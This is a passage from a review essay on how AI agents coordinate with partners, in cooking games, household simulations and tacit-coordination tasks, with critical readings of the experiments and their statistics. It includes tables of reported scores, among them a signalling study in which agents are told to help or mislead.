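People's adjustments can also hide the benefit of an intention model. Suppose an agent without a model has ten clashes per game with a partner who never adjusts, and the model prevents six of them. An attentive person might prevent 80% of the remaining clashes, leaving two without the model and 0.8 with it. The model's benefit would then fall from six clashes to 1.2, which a small experiment could easily miss. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It probably mattered less in Lim and colleagues' trial, where the gain with human partners was about twice the largest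 gain with simulated ones.

Hiding the agent's actions, as Seow and colleagues did, removes much of this adjustment. But it also prevents people from seeing which job the agent has set off to do and turning to other jobs, as the others do in Bob's story. A future experiment could give one group agents with an intention model and another group agents without one, and let only half of the people in each group see the agent's actions. If the model helped only the people who could see the agent, the gain would depend on their response to it. If it helped the others just as much, the agent's own adjustments would be enough to explain the gain.

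## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Lim and colleagues' cook infers its partner's subtask because its designers programmed it to. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* starts without such instructions. It tries actions, receives the team's reward and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. If inferring a partner's intentions increases the team's reward, training might produce that ability, or something that works as well, without anyone programming it.

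### Learning to respond to people

Agents that train only with copies of themselves adapt to those copies' habits. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, which had two pots, such agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top one.

Carroll and colleagues trained another agent alongside a program that imitated people. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, then used part of the recordings to build this program and the rest to build a separate one for testing. In a trial with 60 people, the agent scored significantly higher than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. It used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to choose a route that suited the person's.

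It did this with a network that had no memory and received only the current state of the kitchen, so it couldn't gather evidence over several steps as inverse planning does. But an agent can tell a good deal about what a person is doing from their position, direction and held object, and training can teach it which responses to these cues work well.

### What a memory contains about a partner

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave agents a memory and examined what it came to contain. Each agent was a *recurrent* network, which carries a set of numbers, its *hidden state*, from one timestep to the next. Neither the network's design nor its reward referred to the partner.

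The partner could either prepare soup by putting ingredients in the pot or serve it. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied how long the partner had to wait between actions on each job, and gave the agent an extra action that set the partner's job. Suppose a soup takes 20 actions to prepare and 10 to serve, and the agent acts every 3 timesteps. The partner acts every 2 timesteps when preparing and every 10 when serving. The team can then make a soup about every 40 timesteps if the partner prepares and the agent serves, but only about every 100 if they swap jobs.

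The researchers also trained three comparison agents: one without a memory, one with a single training partner, and one without control over the partner's job. They tested the agents in five small kitchens with partners whose combinations of speeds were new. The full agent served more soup than the agent without a memory and the agent trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at. In a version where the partner's strengths reversed halfway through a game, the full agent moved the partner to the other job and soup production recovered.

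Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether the memory contained the partner's speeds by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a speed from the hidden state. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than they did with random numbers, but they became more accurate as the game went on. They were most accurate for the full agent and least accurate for the agent that could not set its partner's job. The researchers conclude from this that control over the allocation encourages partner modelling.

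The agent trained with a single partner ranked in between, which complicates this conclusion. It had never met partners of different speeds, so it had no reason to learn to represent speed, yet the probes could still partly decode it. A hidden state reflects how the game has gone, and games with slow partners go differently, so some of the probes' accuracy probably comes from those differences and not from a model that the agent uses. The agent without control may also have had less evidence about its partner, which apparently changed jobs only once, halfway through. The full agent's choice of jobs is better evidence than the probes' accuracy that it used what it had learned about its partner.

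Agents that could do well alone had less to gain from learning about their partners. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner's abilities.

In another experiment, the agent could sense only its own position, its direction and what it was holding. Its partner only prepared ingredients, with varying competence. An agent with a memory and varied training partners averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without a memory. The agent could not set its partner's job here, so agents can evidently learn to adapt without that control. But the test was fairly easy, because the agent only had to tell good helpers, which acted at random at most 10% of the time, from nearly useless ones, which did so at least 90% of the time.

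These agents learned about a partner's abilities rather than its intentions. In the main experiment, the agent had no intention to infer because it set the partner's job itself, in effect giving an order that the partner always obeyed. In fluid task allocation, agents don't give such orders, so each has to find out what the other has chosen. The experiment makes it plausible that training could produce a model of intentions when the reward depends on having one, but it does not test this.

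### Choosing among specialists

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did build in a component that infers intentions, and compared their agent with a single trained policy. For each kitchen they first trained ten pairs of agents, giving each agent small random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs developed different habits. They then grouped the pairs by how well their members worked with one another:

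similarity = (sum of the two mixed pairs' scores) / (sum of the two original pairs' scores)

If the original pairs score 200 and 160 and the mixed pairs score 90 each, the similarity is 180/360 = 0.5. In one large kitchen, the ten pairs formed three groups. Ni and colleagues trained a specialist policy to work with each group.

The agent chooses a specialist during a game using networks that predict the partner's intention, defined as the next thing the partner will pick up, put down or deliver, and where. One network was trained on all the groups, and each of the others on a single group. At every timestep, the agent measures how far each group network's predictions differ from the general network's and adds the difference to that group's total. If the general network predicts an 80% chance that the partner will fetch an onion, a group network that predicts 75% adds 0.007 to its group's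 total, while one that predicts 20% adds 0.83. The specialist for the group with the lowest total takes over.

The agent therefore uses intentions to recognise what kind of partner it has. The specialist divides the work according to what it learned in training, whereas Lim and colleagues' cook would leave an onion to a partner because it had inferred that the partner wanted it.

Ni and colleagues tested the agent with ten new partners in seven kitchens and compared it with a single policy trained with all ten training partners. The agent matched or beat that policy in six kitchens when the whole kitchen was visible, and in all seven when only part of it was, though scores were lower overall with the partial view.

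In the hardest kitchen, the researchers also varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. Both methods improved with more partners, but the specialists improved more. Ni and colleagues attribute this to a single policy's tendency to settle on behaviour that works reasonably well with everyone. They illustrate this with a game in which one agent signals a number from 1 to 4 using four letters, and the other has 16 rounds to work out the code. There are 24 codes that give each number its own letter. With few training partners, a single policy did about as well as the specialists, but with many it stopped adapting to the partner's code.

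Scores fell when Ni and colleagues removed the mechanism for choosing a specialist, so adapting to the partner helped. Predicting intentions in particular mattered much less. Average scores were only slightly lower when the networks predicted 11 or 6 broader intentions, or the partner's next movement or button press, instead of the original 44 intentions.

The comparison with the single policy may also favour the specialists. Each specialist seems to have had as much training as the single policy, so a team of three had three times as much. Ni and colleagues don't say whether the single policy had a memory. If it didn't, it could not have used the partner's earlier behaviour, and a recurrent agent like that of Mon-Williams and colleagues would have been a stronger baseline.

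### Failing because the kitchen looks unfamiliar

A trained agent can also do badly with a new partner because the partner's actions lead to unfamiliar states, a problem unrelated to intentions. For example, the agent may never have seen a kitchen with plates left on several counters. Gessler and colleagues describe trained agents that responded to such states by standing in a corner or repeatedly putting down and picking up an onion.

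In one game used to study coordination with new partners, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without knowing Alice's habits. Agents trained in fixed pairs still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

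Gessler and colleagues think that most failures in the 2019 cooking game are of this kind. Their evidence comes from varying the situations in which training games started, which they tried in all five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Score with new partners, ordinary training | Score with new partners, varied starts | Gap from self-play, ordinary training | Gap from self-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
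| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

In two kitchens, agents scored almost as well with new partners as with their training partners. Training from varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and greatly raised scores with new partners in the remaining two kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners, because most of its kitchens have few good strategies and every agent can see everything.

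The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the agents with varied starts still lost about a quarter of their self-play score with new partners. Carroll and colleagues had seen agents in Coordination Ring always walk one way round and repeatedly collide with people coming the other way, so some of the remaining gap may come from conflicting conventions. All ten agents also drew their starting situations from one shared collection, which could have made their habits more similar as well as giving them more experience.

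Even so, a higher score with new partners in this game is weak evidence of partner modelling unless the compared agents trained in equally varied situations. Carroll and colleagues' imitation program behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped mainly because the agent encountered more states. The same could be true of the varied partners in Ruhdorfer's experiments and those of Mon-Williams and colleagues. This explanation is less likely for Ni and colleagues' result, because the single policy and the specialists trained with the same pool of partners.

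Lim and colleagues' cooks, Wang and colleagues' agents and the joint planner can compute an action in any state, so unfamiliar states can't explain their results. The other part of the criticism may still apply, because even a perfect intention model may add little in a small kitchen with few good strategies.

### Why wider experience may not be enough

Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation in 2019. They pointed out that their joint planner also lost points when paired with an imitation of a person, although it could handle any state. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the planner planned for a partner that moved optimally, while the actual partner was far slower. Exposure to more kitchens can't correct that wrong assumption about the partner.

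The criticism also depends on the version of the game. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a version with chopping and plating, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' version than to the onion-soup game. It reports that many different joint plans earn similar rewards in this version, which makes coordination sensitive to conventions.

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained on many goal positions still formed private conventions. They coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new, they scored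 about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate the partner's move. Without this prediction training, the agent scored clearly lower in the cooking game when paired with separately trained agents. With it, the agent outscored five alternatives in a trial with 73 people, in two kitchens it had never trained in. This is a light way of building in a partner model, because the designers specify what the agent must predict and leave training to determine how it represents the partner.

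Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens also show the limits of wider experience. In one, only one agent knows the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot. Varied starts raised scores with new partners from 36 to 112, still well below the 170 in self-play. In two others, the agents have to invent a signal during the game, and average scores with new partners stayed below zero. But these kitchens test whether agents can pass on private information, so they are less useful for studying how two cooks who see everything decide who does what.

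### Four agents and four destinations

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a task much closer to fluid allocation. Four agents start on the central square of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. Every agent can see the whole grid. Any agent can take any destination, so there are 24 equally valid assignments. If each agent chose a destination at random and kept to it, they would cover all four only 9% of the time.

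Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 990 points with copies of themselves but 77 with separately trained partners. Kang and colleagues' agents averaged 982 and 957 respectively. The researchers created training partners that lost points for approaching certain states and so had to find other ways to complete the task. The main agent learned to work with both these partners and copies of itself.

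Kang and colleagues' agents also learned to predict their partners' actions, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers took this component from an earlier method that trains agents with partners that sometimes act at random. That method averaged only 131 points with separately trained partners. Most of the improvement came from adding partners with systematically different habits. Kang and colleagues' agents may have learned to watch where the others were heading and take whatever was left, which would work much like an intention model. We can't tell from the scores whether the agents represent the others' destinations internally or just react to their positions.

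### When the partner is out of sight

An agent that can't see its partner can't react to it, so it has more need of a memory or a model of its partner. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, using a burrito-making game where each agent sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares. Their agent has a recurrent memory and a separate component that estimates where the partner is and what it will do next.

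Yang and colleagues also improved the artificial partners used in training. A network generates these partners by imitating recorded behaviour, and it distinguishes different styles of play better if it learns from what both agents saw. Testing the two changes separately and together in one open kitchen gave these average scores:

| Training partners | Without the belief component | With the belief component |
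|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 163 | 183 |
| Improved generator | 182 | 249 |

The belief component added 20 points with the original partners, little more than the uncertainty in the comparison, and 67 points (37%) with the improved partners, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Estimating only the partner's location or only its actions gave about 212 points. A partner model therefore seems to need varied partners to learn from, and a memory trained only on the team's reward did not fully replace such a model.

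The researchers also switched off the belief component's output after training. Scores fell most with partners who spent the most time out of view, which is consistent with the component filling in what the agent cannot see. However, losing an input it has learned to rely on may hurt an agent more than never having had it. In a trial with 66 people, teams scored higher with this agent than with two alternatives, but the alternatives differed from it in more than the belief component.

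The belief component also had an advantage over an ordinary memory because the researchers trained it with the partner's true locations and actions as correct answers, while the rest of the agent learned only from the reward. The agent may have improved because of this extra training rather than because it had a separate part for modelling its partner.

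## Agents run by large language models

Yang and colleagues had to train their agent in the burrito kitchen first, but an agent run by a large language model can start without such training. A program describes the situation in words, the model outputs an action such as picking up a cup, and ordinary software carries out the movements. Researchers can also tell the model what its partner is doing, or instruct it to predict what the partner will do next, and compare its performance with and without this help.

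Such comparisons can show where coordination fails. An agent may be unable to see what its partner is doing, may see the partner but misjudge which subtask it is pursuing, or may judge correctly but continue with a plan that no longer makes sense.

### Seeing the partner

Szlatincsán and colleagues used 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen, in simulated homes with several rooms. One agent played a robot and the other a person, and both ran on the same language model. They knew where the rooms and furniture were but had to find the objects, and they could not send messages. The researchers could switch three aids on or off separately:

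- *Seeing the partner.* An agent in the same room as its partner receives a short description of what the partner is doing, such as picking up an apple. From another room, it learns only that the partner is busy elsewhere.
- *Object sharing.* Whenever the agents are in the same room, they pool what they know about where objects are and what state they are in. No plans or intentions pass between them.
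- *Required prediction.* Each agent must write down its partner's next action before choosing its own.

They tested all eight combinations with four language models, which makes 32 runs of 1,000 tasks. Without required prediction, this share of the agents' actions consisted of unnecessary rearrangements:

| Language model | Neither aid | Object sharing | Seeing the partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
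| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.3% | 69.6% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 39.4% | 43.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.1% | 27.5% |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models but made little difference to how many tasks the pairs completed. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 82.3% to 83.6%, and the smaller Llama's fell from 60.9% to 58.8%. The researchers ran each setting only once, and differences of three or four points between two runs can easily arise by chance.

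The agents that could see their partner also learned about any objects in the partner's view, so some of the benefit might have come from knowing more about the objects. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because seeing the partner still reduced wasted effort in a further test with the two Llama models, where both agents had complete knowledge of every object at all times. Complete knowledge on its own shortened the jobs by 43%, but 94% of the smaller model's wasted effort and 86% of the larger model's remained. Most of the waste therefore came from poor coordination and not from failing to find things.

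Some subtasks in these homes could go only to the simulated person, because the robot could not clean, fill or pour things or switch appliances on or off. The robot usually finished first and left the person working alone. Its share of the completed subtasks stayed between 52% and 61% in all 32 runs, so seeing the partner helped the agents avoid unnecessary work but did little to change how they divided the rest.

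### Traces in the shared work

An agent can also coordinate by looking at what its partner has already done. A cook who finds a bowl of chopped onions knows that this task is done, even if the other cook is out of sight. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, a term that dates from a 1959 study of how termites build nests by adding material where others have left some.

Rodriguez argues that agents coordinate better through such traces than by reasoning about one another's intentions. The evidence is the timetable experiment, in which agents that only read and changed a shared timetable solved far more problems than agents that talked or worked under a manager. But Rodriguez did not test agents that modelled each other's intentions. The paper's case against them is a theoretical argument about how much computation they need.

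The experiment is also weak evidence about coordination. On the easy problems, one agent alone solved 25 of 30, two agents solved 28, and four solved 25. An agent working alone has nobody to coordinate with, so most of the method's success must come from something else. The method generates many proposals, tries each on a copy of the timetable, and keeps those that improve it. The manager used for comparison always chose the worst part of the timetable, and chose it again if a proposal failed. In two thirds of its runs, it changed nothing in 50 rounds. It also processed about 38,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with 617,000 for the shared-timetable method. A manager that moved on to another part after a failed proposal would have been a fairer comparison.

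Szlatincsán and colleagues' object sharing allows a better comparison because it shows agents the results of a partner's work but not the partner. DeepSeek's agents finished 23% sooner with object sharing and 19% sooner when they could see each other, but seeing each other reduced wasted effort about three times as much. With the smallest model, object sharing raised wasted effort and lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that this model could not infer that its partner had moved the objects because the shared information did not include who had supplied it.

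Object sharing is a limited test of stigmergy, because the agents exchanged information only when they were in the same room. In any setting, though, traces appear only after an agent has done some work, so they can't stop two cooks from setting off for the same onion.

### Predicting the next action

Required prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. DeepSeek's results were the clearest:

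| What DeepSeek's agents had | Robot's predictions of the type of action | Success without prediction | Success with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 27.9% correct | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| Object sharing | 37.1% correct | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Seeing the partner | 43.8% correct | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| Both | 49.0% correct | 82.4% | 80.0% |

More accurate predictions did less harm, which fits Szlatincsán and colleagues' explanation that wrong predictions lead agents to leave subtasks undone. Wasted effort also fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, as we would expect if the agents were giving way to each other more. However, Gemini's results followed the same pattern only loosely, and the Llama models' did not follow it at all.

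The accuracy figures are inflated because they count a prediction as correct if it matches what the partner is already doing. When only the partner's next action counted, accuracy fell by more than a third on average, and the best result was about 35%, or 46% for agents that knew where every object was. An agent that gives up tasks based on such predictions will often leave them to a partner who isn't going to do them. Lim and colleagues' cook takes less risk because it gives up a subtask only to a teammate who is closer.

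The instruction to predict may also have harmed the agents in other ways. It lengthened the prompt by adding a list of the partner's available actions. The model had to fit the prediction and its own reasoning into the same limit of 250 tokens per decision, so it may have planned less carefully. The researchers could test this by asking some agents to write something equally long but unrelated to the partner. They could also count how often an agent abandoned a subtask that its partner never took up. Without these checks, their explanation is plausible but unproven.

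Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Szlatincsán and colleagues calculate a probability of about 1 in 2,000 of seeing so many declines if prediction had no effect. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since the 16 comparisons share the same tasks and only four models. But DeepSeek's largest drop alone is nearly four times its standard error. Prediction also lowered success in all four comparisons where the Llama agents had complete knowledge of the objects, though the larger model lost only 1.6 and 0.6 points.

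### Right about the partner, but still following the old plan

Better predictions will not help an agent that fails to act on them. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* measures this failure as the belief-action gap. When an agent's estimate of its partner's task is correct, the gap is the share of decisions in which the agent still starts or continues a task that doesn't complement the partner's.

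The gap can arise because a language-model agent doesn't reconsider at every step. It chooses a skill, such as fetching and washing a plate, and may take up to 30 timesteps to finish it. If its partner goes to the sink in the meantime, the agent may notice and still keep heading there.

The researchers' agent, BayesBeliefAgent, uses inverse planning to track which of six kinds of work its partner is doing. To set a prior probability for each kind, it counts how many times the partner has completed that kind of work and adds one. If the partner has completed four pieces of work and three were preparing meat, the prior for preparing meat is (3 + 1) / (4 + 6) = 0.4, and the prior for any kind the partner has never done is 0.1. The agent then multiplies each prior by the probability of the partner's actions over at most the last ten timesteps, assuming that the partner moves as the agent itself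 would. Because the counts cover all the work the partner has completed, the agent uses more of its partner's history than Lim and colleagues' cook does.

The agent interrupts its current skill only if its partner's behaviour contradicts a settled belief about what the partner is doing. The agent must have held that belief for at least three updates, with a probability of at least 65%, and at least six timesteps must have passed since its last interruption. The partner's recent actions must also have a combined probability below 0.04 under that belief. Suppose the agent is confident that Ann is washing plates, but she takes several steps, each of which a plate-washer would take with probability 0.3. After two steps the combined probability is 0.09, so the agent continues. After three it is 0.027, so the agent stops and asks the language model for a new skill. The agent checks this before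 updating its belief, because the updated belief may already explain Ann's new direction.

The researchers tested the agent in three kitchens with 12 partners trained by reinforcement learning. They had rewarded or penalised the partners for particular jobs, such as washing plates, so that each had its own preferences. The comparison was with ProAgent, another language-model agent, which asks for a new skill only when the current one has ended or become impossible. In each cell below, the first figure is for BayesBeliefAgent and the second for ProAgent:

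| Kitchen | Correct estimates of the partner's skill | Belief-action gap | Duplicated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.20, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.30 |
| Ring | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.23, 0.30 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.37, 0.41 |

The second set of figures may describe a version of BayesBeliefAgent that never interrupts itself, rather than ProAgent. A caption in the detailed results attributes the figures to that version, and the differences in the gap match those reported for it in all seven settings. If so, both agents estimated the partner's skill by the same method, and their nearly equal accuracy is to be expected. The figures would then not compare BayesBeliefAgent with a rival system, but they would be a better test of interruption, because nothing else would differ between the two agents.

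### How much the interruptions explain

The researchers also removed parts of the agent. These are its average scores in the open kitchen with two of the three groups of partners:

| Version of the agent | Partners with preferences about plates | Partners with preferences about ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the language model its estimate and interrupts | 1,533 | 1,420 |
| Interrupts only | 1,405 | 1,325 |
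| Shows its estimate only | 1,190 | 1,110 |
| Neither | 1,080 | 1,015 |

Telling the language model what the partner was probably doing added about 100 points, which is small compared with the variation between games. Adding interruptions raised the score by more than 300. Even the simplest version's prompt described where the partner stood and what they were holding.

The gain in score was statistically clear only in these two settings, although the belief-action gap shrank clearly in five of the seven. In the ring kitchen with the second group of partners, the version with neither part scored highest, with 607 points to the full agent's 506, though its scores varied very widely. In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks, no version averaged more than 18 points.

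An agent can also get much of the benefit by reconsidering often, without waiting for a contradiction. In the open kitchen with the first group of partners, agents that reconsidered at regular intervals scored 1,490 and interrupted themselves 43 times per game. Agents that reconsidered whenever the partner finished something or picked up a relevant item scored 1,510 and interrupted themselves 169 times. BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself twice. Detecting contradictions avoided many calls to the language model but raised the score little.

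Two interruptions seem too few to explain such a large gain over the version that never interrupts. A skill lasts at most 30 timesteps, so cutting two short can directly save at most 60 of the game's 2,400 timesteps, or 2.5%, yet the average score rose by 29%. An early correction might help the pair play better for the rest of the game, but chance may also have inflated the difference, which has a 95% interval of 75 to 601 points.

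The gap depends on a fixed table of which kinds of work go together. The table counts serving a finished burrito as complementary only when the partner is assembling one, so a cook who serves while the partner washes plates adds to the gap, although this is a sensible division of labour. Two cooks preparing meat for two different orders also count as a failure. The measure is useful for comparing agents, but a gap of 0.20 does not mean that one in five of those decisions was a mistake.

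At least one of two agents trained by reinforcement learning, GAMMA and TALENTS, outscored BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. In the ring kitchen with partners that had preferences about cooking jobs, TALENTS scored 935 and BayesBeliefAgent at most 285. TALENTS also adapts to its partner, by identifying which of several learned styles of play best fits the partner's actions. The researchers attribute most of BayesBeliefAgent's shortfall to the language model's planning.

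### A partner model that is not written down

The agents described so far stated their view of the partner in words or as a short list of probabilities. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOM2VEC* that a written description tends to commit an agent to a single guess. They trained a language model to represent its partner in the numbers it computes internally, which could in principle keep several possibilities open.

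While a language model writes, it represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. Sivakumaran and colleagues had an agent and a partner, both copies of the model Qwen3-8B, play together, and recorded the partner's lists at ten points in its written reasoning. They then trained the agent to produce ten similar lists from its own view of the game. Training rewarded only the similarity between the agent's lists and the partner's, not the game score. During play, the agent produces its ten lists, then writes its reasoning and chooses an action.

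The researchers tested the agent in three kitchens from the 2019 cooking game, with 30 games in each. They also asked each agent 300 multiple-choice questions about which of six subtasks its partner was pursuing:

| Agent | Average score | Correct about the partner's subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 53.0% |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 | 55.0% |
| Trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning | 97.6 | 59.3% |
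| Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent | 98.9 | 60.3% |
| Trained to produce the ten lists | 106.7 | 62.3% |
| Told its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 | Not tested |

Training with the ten lists raised the score by 12 points, about half the gain from telling an agent its partner's actual intention. The trained agent correctly named its partner's subtask only 2 percentage points more often than the adaptive agent, which is within the margin of error for 300 questions, but it scored about 8 points more. This suggests that it made better use of the information it had.

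Another possibility is that training improved its cooking in general. The partner was a copy of the same model in the same kitchen, so much of its reasoning was presumably about how to make soup. The agent that learned to write summaries had access to the same reasoning and improved far less, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Knowing the partner's intention also raised scores less than having a more capable partner. When one of the two untrained agents ran on the much stronger GPT-5.4, the average score rose from 96 to 167, whereas perfect knowledge of the partner had added only 23 points. Much of the difference probably comes from better planning, though GPT-5.4 may also be better at adapting to others. The ten lists still added 17 points in this mixed team and 8 with a partner from Google's Gemma family, although the agent had trained with neither partner.

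### Telling a model how deeply to reason

Instructing a model to use theory of mind may have little effect on its behaviour. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 13 models, 11 of which could process images, in 200 trials each. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward, and the other had to work it out from the first agent's movements, gaze, facial expressions and occasional speech. The first agent was supposed to help in some trials and mislead in others.

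The researchers also told the first agent whether to consider what the other would believe. In the competitive trials, an agent that ignores the other's beliefs should walk to the reward and reveal its location, while one that considers them should lead the other to the empty box. The image-processing models showed no reliable change of this kind.

Yan and colleagues found failures in both giving signals and responding to them. Most models did not move or look consistently towards either box. One 14-billion-parameter model clearly signalled the right box when it was supposed to help, but the other agent's choices were almost unrelated to its signals. Only PCM-LLM, which the same group had built earlier with an explicit link from beliefs to actions, succeeded at both giving and responding to signals. On a scale from −1 to 1, the second agent's tendency to follow the first agent's signals was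 0.90 when the first agent ignored its beliefs and −0.44 when the first agent tried to deceive it. Training two other models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions did not give them this ability, and both did worse in the cooperative trials.

PCM-LLM's success is not surprising, because it relies on a hand-built theory-of-mind component. The other models had at most 15 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The task also involved passing on or concealing private information rather than dividing up work. The results still show that specifying an order of theory of mind in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will act accordingly. Similarly, in the burger game with people, a theory of mind had no significant effect on the team's score.

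### Choosing at the same moment

When two agents must choose simultaneously, neither has any behaviour to interpret, but they can coordinate if one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. In one version of the task, players scored only if they chose the same option as an unseen partner.

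The researchers scored coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen players agree, multiplied by the number of options, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, models from the Llama family 2.50 and models from the Qwen family 2.14. With five options, a score of 2.18 means that two people agree 44% of the time. People did clearly better on these questions than groups that mixed models from different families. Like agents in self-play, models from one family may agree because they share habits that other partners lack.

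When asked to match a partner's choice from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the options. Picking the first option works only if both players see the list in the same order.

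Telling the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham made them agree with one another more often, but was less successful at making them agree with people. Mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lowered the agreement score by 0.87 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.49 with the Nottingham prompt.

Aharon and colleagues' second game is closer to dividing up subtasks. Two players see several discs on a board, and each decides separately which player should get each disc. If they agree, that player earns the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Each player keeps their own earnings, so their interests partly conflict, unlike those of cooks with a shared reward.

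The researchers combined the models' choices with choices people had made in an earlier experiment. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-oss-120B and its human partner earned 60.6 points in total. When the prompt told the model to anticipate the other player and prefer discs that player was unlikely to take, they earned 61.6. For a smaller version of the model, the total rose from 47.3 to 50.7. The instruction asks the model both to predict and to give way, so these gains can't show how much the prediction contributed.

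A fixed rule did better than either model. Two people earned 51.5 points in total. The total rose to 65.6 when a program that assigned every disc to the nearer player replaced one of them, although the program did not try to predict the person's choices.
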